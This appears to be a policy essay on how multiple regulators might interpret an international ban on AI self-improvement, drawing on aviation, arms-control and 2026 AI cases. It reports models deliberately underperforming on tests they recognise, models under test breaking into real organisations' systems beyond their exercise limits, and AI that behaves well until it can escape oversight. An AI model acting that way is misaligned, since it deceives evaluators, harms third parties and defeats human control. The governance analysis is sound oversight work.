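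Regulators will probably also use AI to read technical submissions. If all five use the same model, or models with similar training, a passage that misleads one could mislead the rest. The system under examination could also give five honest evaluators the same false result by hiding its ability to improve itself. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) cites research showing that frontier models can deliberately underperform on tests they recognise.

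Mehta proposes measuring how thoroughly a model has been tested in weighted hours. Hours count for less when the evaluators are less independent or have limited access. An hour with only ordinary outside access counts a fifth as much as an hour with full access to the model's internals. Mehta would also discount hours spent repeating tests that others had already exhausted. The weights are only placeholders, but a treaty could apply the same idea to regulators, so that five approvals based on one test report would count as fewer than five.

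Independence also requires different methods. Barnett (1990), in *The Virtues of Redundancy in Legal Thought*, points out that engineers often install identical backups because they fear a part will break, whereas in law a method of reasoning can work perfectly and still give the wrong answer. He therefore recommends checking a legal conclusion by several methods. If they agree, the conclusion deserves more confidence, and if they disagree, someone should look at it again. One AI regulator might study how an agent behaves in tests, while another examines its internal workings and a third searches the company's records for changes nobody reviewed. An agent that behaved well only in tests would find it harder to deceive all three.

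### Checks that create new dangers

Robert Cover defended overlapping courts partly because one can correct another's mistakes. The political scientist Scott Sagan was more sceptical about overlapping safeguards, warning in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that hiring more guards for nuclear sites after the attacks of September 2001 could make the sites less secure.

One reason is that an extra safeguard can cause a disaster. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes Sagan's example of an airliner, where an extra engine can keep the plane flying if the others fail but can also explode and destroy them. Boeing concluded that its 777 would be safer with two engines than with three or more. With AI, the corresponding danger is theft. If five evaluators each hold a copy of a dangerous model, and each has a 1 per cent chance of losing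 it to hackers in a given year, the chance of at least one theft is almost 5 per cent. Evaluators with full access do the most valuable work under Mehta's measure, but the theft of their copies would also be the most dangerous.

People may also take more risks because they trust the backup. Sagan's example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after cold weather stiffened the rubber seals in a booster rocket. The night before, four senior managers at the company that made the booster had supported a delay. They changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them that there was a second seal, but the cold had affected both. An AI company might similarly give an agent more freedom because it assumes that one of five regulators would object if the agent were unsafe. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan simulated Sagan's ideas and found that this overconfidence did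 not reduce security by itself, but left a system more exposed to a shared failure. The result depends on relationships that Ghaffarzadegan assumed because there was little real data on security.

Finally, people may do less work when they know others are checking. More than 100 people reviewed NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed in 2004, apparently because someone had installed switches upside down. Norman suspects the number of reviewers was part of the problem. In Sagan's model of this effect, a single guard is 75 per cent effective, and each additional guard reduces everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so six guards are useless.

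Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, showed that the result depends heavily on how each new guard is assumed to affect the others. If each one instead cuts the others' effectiveness by 15 per cent of its current level, the force becomes considerably more effective than it ever does in Sagan's version and never collapses. If the cut is 5 per cent, the force soon approaches complete effectiveness. Bunn noted that no public data showed which assumption was right, and recommended using mock attacks to find out. Governments could test AI regulators similarly, by submitting a project with a hidden violation and counting how many regulators notice it.

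When each interpreter has a veto, laziness alone would have to be extreme to cancel the benefit of having several. Five independent interpreters would each have to miss 63 per cent of dangerous systems to be collectively as unreliable as one careful interpreter who misses 10 per cent. But lazy interpreters are unlikely to stay independent. If four of them skim the file and adopt the fifth's conclusions, the five approvals together are about as reliable as the fifth's alone.

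### Appeals against a veto

An any-veto rule would stop 41 per cent of safe projects, which is a strong reason to allow appeals. Under the interim rule considered earlier, one regulator's objection would pause a project until a panel released it. This may be much less safe than a pure veto. If each of the five regulators misses 10 per cent of dangerous projects, at least one will object to nearly every dangerous project, and the company will appeal. A one-person panel with the same error rate would then release 10 per cent of them, making the rule no safer than a single interpreter, though it would reduce wrongful bans to about 4 per cent of safe projects.

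If three panel members judge independently and must all agree before they release a project, the chance of a wrongful permission falls to about 0.1 per cent, while wrongful bans rise to about 11 per cent. This is about a hundredfold reduction in fatal errors compared with a single interpreter, with almost the same number of wrongful bans. The reduction depends on the members' independence. A panel that only reread the developer's file would repeat any mistake the file had caused, so it should be able to order its own tests.

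## Whether experimentation survives irreversible harm

The interpreters in those calculations never improve. A regulator that misses 10 per cent of dangerous projects in its first year still misses 10 per cent in its tenth. Real regulators might improve, especially if they used the experimentalist method, in which local bodies try different approaches and compare the results. If a few years of disagreement cut everyone's error rate to 2 per cent, that could justify a fair number of mistakes, depending on what the mistakes were.

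### What learning by trial requires

In the earlier example, two countries had different approval rules for AI agents. Peer reviewers could learn which rule worked better because failures were survivable, visible and traceable to the rule behind them, and any harm stayed in the country that had chosen the rule. Catastrophic AI harm puts all four conditions in doubt.

Experimentation works only if people survive their mistakes and can act on what they learn. If an agent redesigns its successor and people permanently lose control of the result, they won't be able to review the failure and try again. Most AI failures, however, can be corrected. A tax office whose agent miscalculates refunds can repay people and switch the agent off, so governments can still learn a great deal about AI by trial and error.

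Failures also have to become known, and outsiders see little of what happens inside AI companies. In autumn 2026, METR, an independent evaluator, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, a leading developer. METR had unusually good access, but Anthropic could redact anything that was not public. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That reason is sensible, and METR still published its main conclusions about risk. But a regulator in Brazil that wanted to learn from the case would have to accept much of it without seeing the evidence.

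Even people with the evidence may not know what caused a failure. METR adds that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) gives a general reason to expect this by treating AI as a complex system, in which many parts interact and a small cause can have large and distant effects. For instance, one model's output often ends up in the training data of later models, so errors can compound over several generations. If a third-generation model misbehaved, reviewers might not be able to tell whether the cause was one country's standing approval, another's weak testing or a fault in the model two generations earlier.

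Louis Brandeis, a justice of the US Supreme Court, wrote in 1932 that a state could try new policies "without risk to the rest of the country". Most policy experiments largely meet that condition, but experiments with AI often do not. Kolt and colleagues point out that a minor defect in a widely used model can spread to everything built on it. A self-replicating system could even spread to countries that had banned it.

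### The value of waiting

Economists have studied a similar problem in land development. A developer can build in a wild valley now or later, but nobody can restore the valley afterwards. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that planners who compare only the average benefits of building and preserving will build too often if they could learn more by waiting. Preserving the valley leaves both choices open. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open its option value, and even a planner who is not averse to risk should count it.

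The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein applied this idea to regulation. His article *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) argues that regulators who know little about an irreversible harm should pay for precautions now to buy an "option" to prevent it later. His *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008) compares this to buying land whose gold costs too much to extract. The owner may never dig, but could if the cost fell.

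Suppose an AI company wants to let its agent redesign the next model. There is a 95 per cent chance that the project is safe and will yield a gain of 10 units, and a 5 per cent chance that it is unsafe and will cause a loss of 1,000. If a regulator permits the project now, the expected value is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 1,000 = −40.5. If the regulator refuses it permanently, the value is 0. But suppose a test would reveal whether the project is safe, and the test and the delay together would reduce the value by 2. The regulator could then test the project and permit it only if it passed, which has an expected value of 0.95 × 10 − 2 = 7.5.

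Real tests of AI agents sometimes give wrong results. If the test in this example missed a tenth of unsafe projects, waiting would be worth only 2.5, and if it missed more than 15 per cent, the regulator would do better to refuse outright. Knowledge about AI also tends to arrive gradually, and Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) complained that existing risk-management theory gave poor guidance for such cases. Still, the example shows why waiting can be better than approving or refusing a project immediately.

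If one country decides for itself, it receives the whole gain and pays the whole cost of the test, but it would suffer only a fiftieth of the harm, which would spread around the world. Permitting the project is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 20 = 8.5 to that country.

| Choice | Value to the world | Value to the country |
|---|---|---|
| Permit now | −40.5 | 8.5 |
| Wait for the test | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Refuse for good | 0 | 0 |

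The country permits the project, and the world can expect to lose. The unilateralist's curse arises because somebody is too optimistic, but this country's regulator may have estimated the danger perfectly, and better information would not change its decision. Waiting is better for the world whenever the chance of disaster is above 0.2 per cent, but it is better for this country only when the chance is above 10 per cent.

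If fifty such countries reason the same way about their own projects, and the losses add up, each can expect to gain 9.5 from its own project and lose 50 from all the projects together, leaving it 40.5 worse off than if no country had gone ahead. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is 92 per cent.

I made these numbers up, and nobody knows the real ones. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* gives that uncertainty as one reason to take special precautions against the worst case when catastrophe is possible. Another reason is that people tend to underestimate how much an unlikely catastrophic loss matters.

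Some people would also object to putting a number on the loss. Sunstein's second conception of irreversibility covers losses that differ in kind from anything gained in exchange, such as the extinction of a species. He does not treat such losses as infinitely bad, and he says this conception supports no particular policy. But if permanent loss of human control over AI is a loss of this kind, other countries have a further reason to object when one government quantifies it on their behalf.

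### Experiments with methods

Waiting is worthwhile only if someone can develop a good test, and having many regulators could help with that. They can all forbid the same conduct but try different ways of detecting it. One regulator might inspect AI companies every month, while another makes unannounced visits twice a year. One might ask for a short report on every unexplained action by an agent, and another for a full report on only the serious ones. One might inspect a company once an agent has written a tenth of a model's training code, while another waits until it has written half.

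Regulators could compare these inspection methods by planting the same harmless violations in each country. This experiment easily meets the conditions for learning, because the people who planted a violation know where it is and nobody gets hurt if the inspectors miss it. Governments can therefore find out which inspections work without letting an agent redesign its successor unsupervised.

Countries can safely differ over how much agent-written code should trigger an inspection, as long as the least demanding threshold is still adequate. But a threshold below which an agent may change its successor without any review permits those changes, so a country that sets it high puts everyone at risk.

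A bad method of enforcing a ban can also, in effect, permit what the ban forbids. If a country replaces its inspectors with an untested automated monitor, a company may break the ban without anyone noticing. The country should run the monitor alongside the inspectors until it catches at least as many planted violations as they do. Running both is expensive, but like the cost of 2 in the worked example, the expense provides information before anyone takes the risk.

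### The testing incidents of 2026

In 2026 several AI models under test entered the computer systems of real organisations without authorisation. The incidents affected real people, but they were not catastrophic: no one died, and people could study what happened. They are probably the best recent evidence of how much people can learn about dangerous AI from limited failures.

Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 records of past tests and found its first three cases, which it disclosed on 30 July. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), that search missed some records. In August, staff found a fourth case, from January, while assembling files for METR. The company then widened its search to about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. All four cases occurred in tests that the same outside partner had built, where a configuration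 error had connected the models to the internet.

Britain's AI Security Institute detected a separate incident in its own testing and reported it on 4 August. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute had deliberately given the model Claude Mythos 5 internet access, as was its standard practice at the time. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the limits of the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. OpenAI had disclosed in July that its models had breached Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In September Google said that one of its Gemini models had entered three companies' systems.

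People did learn from these failures. The British institute no longer gives models internet access by default in such tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes changes Anthropic made in August and attributes the failures to poor operational security and to two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Having several bodies involved also helped, since Anthropic might have taken much longer to find the January case if it had not been preparing files for an outside evaluator.

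Even so, that case went unnoticed for about seven months while Anthropic had the records. Such a delay is embarrassing for a break-in with limited effects, but it would be far too long if a system were copying itself to untraceable computers. People also learn from near misses mainly about dangers that appear in a mild form first. A reckless model shows warning signs, but one that behaves well until it has a reliable way to escape may show none.

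The incidents also complicate the distinction between methods and permission. While evaluators were testing what the models could do, the models did some of the things that a red line might forbid. The shared prohibition should therefore include a minimum standard for containing tests, rather than leave containment entirely to each country as it would other methods.

### The dispute over Europe's research exemption

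The European Union had to work out whether its law covered incidents of this kind. The Commission was already discussing them with OpenAI and Anthropic by 1 August, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). The next day, its AI Office gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Constantin's *'AI must remain under human direction'* (2026) reported in October that the office had found the two companies' voluntarily submitted documents insufficient and had sent them formal requests for information. The requests covered, among other subjects, whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

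By early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations, which could begin that month or in January and lead to fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's yearly sales. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who would say only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

The EU AI Act's exemptions for research create a legal difficulty. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) examined these exemptions before the incidents. One arguably covers research, testing and development that a company does before it puts a model to use. Another covers models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. On Pistillo's reading, the Act generally applies once a company starts using a model for its own work, even if it never sells the model, unless that work is purely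 scientific research.

Law firms have given clients more reassuring advice. Quinn Emanuel advises that a model does not count as general-purpose under the Act while its developer uses it solely for research, development or prototyping before release. Weil's *Are you a GPAI model provider* says that models used only inside a company are generally outside the Act, unless they are essential to a product or service or affect the rights of individuals. A model that broke into other people's computers could well meet the last condition, though Weil was not writing about such a case.

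The Commission takes a broader view. It told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that developers of advanced models must assess and reduce serious risks, including loss of control, from the start of the main training run until the model is retired. It has also said that OpenAI failed to file a report the Act required about its models' escape from a test in May. So the Commission apparently thinks the Act covers at least some testing. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that experts have no clear consensus. He describes the Act as product legislation, built around the moment a company places something on the market.

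The Commission's answer leaves open whether the Act covers a model that its developer never releases. Pistillo warns against confusing this question with the duties that apply before a model's release. OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face breach found that an internal-only research model had the largest confirmed role. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that unreleased models may fall under the Act, and says the question matters especially for AI that builds new versions of itself, because that work often happens inside the company.

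The AI company in the running example faces the same question. Its agent may never go on sale, and the agent's main job is to help build the next model. If the law firms are right, European law may not cover what the research director allowed the agent to do, but if Andrš is right, the company may have to assess and reduce the risks of that work.

In Europe, the AI Office alone enforces the rules for general-purpose models, according to Tech Policy Press' *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act*. But more than four months after the first disclosures, it had not publicly settled how the exemption applied to them, and European courts could still overrule whatever it decided. Until somebody decides, each developer can act on the reading it prefers, much as it could if several authorities disagreed.

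### Wrong and outdated central readings

Pluralists can fairly answer that a central interpreter also experiments, but on everyone at once. Suppose a treaty's council rules that the ban on self-improvement does not cover successor models, and its ruling binds every regulator. If the council is wrong, its mistake is as irreversible as a national regulator's would be and reaches much further. The mistake may also be harder to notice, because no stricter country remains for comparison.

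A mistaken ban can also do lasting damage. Sunstein (2003) argues in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that a strong duty to avoid risk gives no guidance, because strict regulation and doing nothing both create risks. A council that forbade agents to do any AI research might delay a new drug or a better method of controlling AI. In the worked example, refusing permanently loses the 7.5 that waiting for the test would have been worth. Waiting also becomes a permanent refusal if nobody ever develops the test.

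Treaties are not well designed for undoing this kind of mistake. Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) surveys arms-control and environmental agreements, from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement, and finds none that sets specific criteria for ending the agreement entirely. They mostly deal with a state that wants to leave before the treaty has achieved its purpose. Cihon and colleagues warn that locking in an inadequate central structure could be worse than fragmentation, partly because an ineffective institution can block better ones.

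Finke recommends restricting development for a fixed period. A new organisation, set up at the start, would use that time to work out when development could safely resume. The time limit makes a bad interpretation less permanent, but Finke notes that if the end date is known, developers could spend the period preparing for a rush, and lobbyists would know exactly when to press for an end to the restrictions.

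Even a correct reading can go out of date. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives METR's latest estimates of AI progress, based largely on software tasks. The length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured in skilled human working time, is doubling about every 3.6 months, and public models now reach up to 27 hours. A reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent under every variation tried, although the task lengths themselves were much less certain.

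The Scher draft sets review conferences three years apart. That is long enough for ten doublings, which would turn 27 hours into more than thirteen years of full-time work. The trend may not last that long, and the draft's own limits should slow it, but the delegates could easily be reviewing a rule written for a different technology. International negotiations can take much longer than three years. The Uruguay Round of trade talks lasted 91 months, as Cihon and colleagues note, which is long enough for about 25 doublings.

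The AI Act shows both the problem and a partial answer. The Commission proposed it in 2021 without a chapter on general-purpose models, which the Parliament and the member states' governments added during the negotiations. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that the EU published the law in 2024, amended it in 2026 and will not apply it in full until 2028.

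However, the EU can revise parts of the AI Act without passing a new law, and a panel of 60 independent experts advises the AI Office on how to classify and evaluate models. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) describes the Act as a space for perpetual experimentation and regulatory learning, and as less stable as a result. Central bodies can therefore learn, and some can act quickly, as the technical director-general in the Scher draft could.

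Kolt and colleagues want rules for AI to come early and to adapt as knowledge improves. They compare early action to closing borders in a pandemic, which works best before anyone knows much about the disease and may achieve little once it has spread. This is a good reason to let national regulators tighten a ban on self-improvement without waiting for a conference. It is a much weaker reason to let them relax the ban, because a mistaken permission is usually harder to undo than a mistaken ban.

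## What happened when authorities read the same safety rule differently

A government that thinks a shared ban is being applied too loosely can apply it more strictly at home, but how much that protects people depends on what other governments do next. No international AI red line has been in force long enough to provide an example. The nearest evidence comes from three older disputes, over an airliner, missile defences and nuclear tests, and from two disputes in 2026 over AI products.

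### The Boeing 737 MAX

On 10 March 2019 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed soon after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. Another plane of this new model had crashed off Indonesia less than five months earlier, killing 189. Aviation regulators around the world apply much the same rule, that an aircraft may fly only while it is safe. They disagreed about how much they had to know before deciding that the 737 MAX was unsafe.

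China's regulator ordered its airlines to ground the MAX by 6 p.m. on 11 March, and Indonesia followed nine hours later. That same day the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had certified the plane, reaffirmed that it was airworthy and said it had no evidence from the crashes to justify acting. About twenty more authorities grounded the MAX or closed their airspace to it on 12 March, including those of Singapore, Australia, India, Britain and the European Union. Canada's transport minister said on 12 March that he would still fly on one. The next day he received new information and closed Canadian airspace to the MAX, and President Trump announced the American grounding later that day. By 18 March all 387 MAX planes were grounded.

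The FAA wanted evidence from the crashes before it grounded the planes. The European agency grounded them, citing the similarities between the two accidents, how unusual it was for such a new model to have two fatal crashes in under six months, and its own lack of direct access to the investigation. The European agency therefore counted missing evidence as part of the case for grounding the planes, while the FAA treated it as a reason to keep them flying.

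Before the crashes, regulators judged the plane much less independently. The country that builds an airliner normally certifies it, and other regulators check that certificate instead of repeating the work. The FAA let Boeing's own staff do much of the assessment. Boeing presented the MAX as another version of the long-established 737, which limited the cost of certifying it and retraining pilots. It also added software that could push the plane's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. The FAA and the European agency both approved the plane in 2017.

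Nobody grounded the MAX after the first crash. The FAA told airlines to remind pilots how to respond if the plane pitched down by itself, and regulators elsewhere largely went along. That winter the FAA estimated that the fault, if left unfixed, might cause about fifteen more crashes over the life of the fleet. The agency let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

Dozens of authorities therefore shared one mistake for nearly two years, then corrected it within days of a second crash. Pluralists can fairly say that a world regulator run like the FAA would have kept the plane in the air longer. But the other regulators did not judge the plane independently until after that crash. If the first failure had been a loss of control over an AI system, China's quick decision would have come too late.

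No foreign regulator could give orders to the FAA, and each grounding covered only the airlines and airspace of the authority that ordered it. But each new closure left fewer places where the aircraft could fly, which made the FAA's permission less useful. An AI company that trains a model in a domestic data centre does not depend on foreign regulators in this way, unless it needs chips or customers from their countries.

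Afterwards, the stricter authorities stopped relying on the FAA's judgment. The FAA let the plane fly again in November 2020. The European agency waited until January 2021, after its own review, and Chinese airlines did not resume flights until January 2023. The grounding was justified, but it cost Boeing about $20 billion directly.

### The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited defences against nuclear missiles. The United States and the Soviet Union feared that if either had a good defence, the other would build more missiles to overwhelm it. They agreed not to "develop, test, or deploy" defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land.

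In 1983 President Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, a missile defence that might use lasers and other weapons in space. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union seemed to forbid even testing them. In October 1985 his administration announced a broader reading, under which both countries could develop and test such weapons and the treaty limited only their deployment.

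The treaty defined a missile defence as a system "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. The administration's lawyers concluded from the word "currently" that the ban covered only the technology of 1972. They also cited an attached statement in which the two countries promised to discuss limits on any future systems based on "other physical principles". They argued that this promise would have been pointless if the treaty already banned such systems.

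Defenders of the traditional reading answered that "currently" only described what existed when the treaty was signed. They thought the attached statement still had a purpose, because it dealt with fixed land-based defences, the only kind the treaty let the parties develop. The dispute closely resembles the one over whether a ban on AI systems improving "themselves" covers their successors. In both, a government that wants to use a new technology can find a respectable argument that the existing wording does not cover it.

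The administration partly retreated within about a week. Secretary of State George Shultz said the broad reading was fully justified but the programme would keep to the narrow one for the time being. The Soviet government and several American allies had objected, but the Senate's resistance was more effective. Senators said the Nixon administration had presented the narrow reading when it asked the Senate to approve the treaty, and that a later president could not replace that reading alone.

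Sam Nunn, who chaired the Senate's Armed Services Committee, studied the records of the negotiations and of the Senate's approval, and told the Senate in March 1987 that they did not support the administration's reading. Later that year Congress refused to fund tests that only the broad reading would have allowed. When the Senate approved a separate treaty on medium-range missiles in 1988, it added a condition that the United States would interpret that treaty as the president and the Senate had both understood it at the time. The Clinton administration formally returned to the narrow reading in 1993.

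The strict reading prevailed without a court ruling. The treaty's joint commission could only discuss complaints. Congress prevailed because it controlled the money, much as in the mutual review that Stith prefers. The case is good evidence that a second interpreter inside a country can restrain a government that wants to loosen a safety rule.

This case is weaker evidence than it looks, however. Space weapons were many years from working, so the narrow reading barely constrained the administration at first. Congress also had about two years to act, and there might be less time in a dispute over AI. In 2002 the United States lawfully withdrew from the treaty to build missile defences, so upholding the narrow reading had preserved the ban only for as long as both governments wanted one.

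### The nuclear test ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which the UN General Assembly adopted in September 1996, forbids any nuclear explosion but does not define one. The definition matters to weapons laboratories because some of their experiments can release tiny amounts of nuclear energy. During the negotiations, several nuclear powers wanted to exempt small explosions but disagreed on the limit. They eventually accepted a "zero yield" reading, which forbids experiments that set off a self-sustaining chain reaction, however small, but allows "subcritical" tests, which stop short of one.

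The treaty still lacks a body that could rule on disputes, because it has never entered into force. Entry into force requires ratification by 44 named states, including every country with a significant nuclear programme in the 1990s. *Договор, не испытанный временем* (Kommersant, September 2026), a Russian newspaper article on the treaty's thirtieth anniversary, puts the total number of ratifications at 179. The United States and China have signed but not ratified, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. The Russian government blames the United States for the deadlock.

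A network of sensors already monitors for explosions, but nobody can demand an inspection until the treaty is in force. According to Kommersant's *«Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям»* (2026), an interview with the treaty organisation's head, Robert Floyd, about 250 experts from more than 60 countries took part in a practice inspection that November.

American officials have said since 2019 that Russia has probably broken the zero-yield standard. In February 2026, one accused China of a secret test in June 2020. President Trump had made similar accusations against both countries in late 2025, and both deny them (Lederer, 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*, Associated Press).

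None of the three governments openly argues that small explosions are legal. They now disagree mostly about facts, specifically whether anyone has secretly done what all three say is forbidden. A limit of zero is clear but hard to verify, because a tiny explosion can look like a minor earthquake or a mining blast. A government can muffle a test further by "decoupling" it, or setting it off inside a large underground cavity. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes an American experiment meant to make such tests easier to detect.

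This complicates the argument that precise limits leave treaty parties less to dispute. A higher limit, such as the 150 kilotons of the 1974 agreement, is easier to check from a distance but permits larger explosions. A ban on "any unreviewed change" by an AI agent would resemble the zero-yield rule, because its meaning would leave little to dispute but inspectors might never find a single small breach.

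Suspicion about the facts has begun to weaken the shared reading anyway. In October 2025 Trump said the United States would test "on an equal basis" with other countries, though his energy secretary said the tests would not involve nuclear explosions. Lederer reports that the United States and Russia both threatened to resume testing, and that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, warned in August 2026 of reciprocal tests and an arms race. In mid-November Floyd was still discussing how to preserve the global moratorium, so it had survived until then, at least officially.

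The moratorium has nonetheless held well for a rule with no final interpreter. Only North Korea has openly tested a nuclear weapon this century. It is hard to tell how much the shared reading contributed. The United States had already carried out more than a thousand tests and could rely on that data and on computer models, so it gave up less by stopping than a newcomer would have. One small secret test would also do little immediate damage. The danger is that other countries would respond, and diplomats would have some time to prevent that, whereas they might have none after a first breach of a ban on self-replicating AI.

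### Sexualised images made with Grok

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X could ask Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photos. Privacy International's *Collateral Damage* describes how users did this with ordinary photos that women, celebrities, politicians and reportedly minors had posted online. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, cites research by the Center for Countering Digital Hate that puts the number of images showing child sexual abuse at 23,000 or more.

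The harm was grave, and many victims will never get every copy removed. It was not catastrophic in the sense used here, because it did not threaten whole societies and people could always switch the feature off. The case is mainly useful for seeing how quickly different authorities respond to the same AI system and whether they follow one another.

Nearly all of the authorities had laws against sexual images of children, and many had laws against fake sexual images of adults, but the authorities did not share one text.

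| Date in 2026 | Authority | Action | Rules used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 January | India's technology ministry | Gave X 72 hours to act and report back | Information technology law |
| 10 January | Indonesia's communications ministry | Blocked Grok | Rules on prohibited online content |
| 11 January | Malaysia's communications regulator | Blocked Grok | Communications law |
| By 12 January | Ofcom, Britain's media regulator | Opened an investigation | Online Safety Act |
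| 14 January | California's attorney general | Opened an investigation | State laws on sexual images and business practices |
| 26 January | European Commission | Opened an investigation | Digital Services Act |

X first limited Grok's image tools on its network to paying users. On 14 January it said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, and would block users from generating such images where they were illegal. Indonesia and Malaysia restored access within a few weeks, after X gave assurances.

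There is little evidence that the Asian blocks set off the Western investigations that followed. Ofcom had contacted X several days before Indonesia acted, and the Commission had ordered the company to preserve documents. The authorities were all reacting to the same news reports and would probably have acted anyway. X more plausibly retreated because of their combined pressure than because of any one decision, although Indonesia and Malaysia did show that governments were willing to cut off the service.

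A block in one country also gave its own citizens limited protection, because a user elsewhere could still alter an Indonesian woman's photo. X's promise to follow local law had a similar weakness, since it left people most exposed to users in countries with the weakest rules. Because this harm crosses borders so easily, the promise came close to an any-permit rule.

The slower authorities had larger powers. Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) noted that Ofcom could fine X up to 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue. In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit images remained on the platform. Ofcom was still issuing updates on its investigation in October, and Vergnolle was still waiting for the outcome of the European investigation on 3 December.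 A specific EU ban on AI "nudification" tools took effect in the first week of December, almost a year after the scandal began.

Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed the new ban, since it already had rules it had not enforced. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services every year. X had published three of these assessments, and none covered Grok. In one, X rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok because it was either part of X's own service or a closely related system.

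On this point there was a real disagreement about what a rule meant, and the company's reading prevailed for years because no regulator had overruled it. An AI company could similarly read Europe's research exemption broadly and leave its agent's work on the next model out of a risk report.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic's terms allowed the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, to use its Claude models for analysing foreign intelligence and even for offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept those two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

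Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do with data about Americans. He said the company understood that the Defense Department, not private firms, made military decisions. The department held that the law already set the limits and that a supplier should not add its own. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the company's concerns understandable but said other suppliers would never hold a veto over the military.

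Critics of Anthropic raised a serious operational concern. Under Secretary Emil Michael said the company's leaders had told him the department would have to call them in real time to ask for an exception. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that the armed forces cannot plan properly if a critical supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product.

Anthropic and the department were fighting over who had the final say on the limits, but in practice Anthropic would have had very little control over how the department applied them. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that the limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the department asked Claude to do, and could not alter or shut down a model once the department had installed it. The department alone would therefore usually have decided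 whether a particular operation counted as lethal autonomous warfare.

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree to supply Claude without the limits. If it refused, he said, he would either label it a "supply chain risk", a category created for possible saboteurs, or use emergency powers to force it to comply. About an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic, and he signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close here" on new contract language.

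Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because the department had relied on two similar statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures in March and ruled in August that they were unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. In Washington, the appeals court refused in April to suspend the parallel designation. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the judges weighed financial harm to one company against interference with military supplies during an active conflict.

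The same court upheld that designation on 25 September by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the judges thought Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. The dissenting judge argued that a contractor who openly enforces its restrictions is not the kind of risk the law describes. Lin's ruling remained in effect.

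One court has held that the government may treat Anthropic as a supply chain risk, and another has held that it may not. In October, Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the Washington case. On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that they probably would, since the court had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

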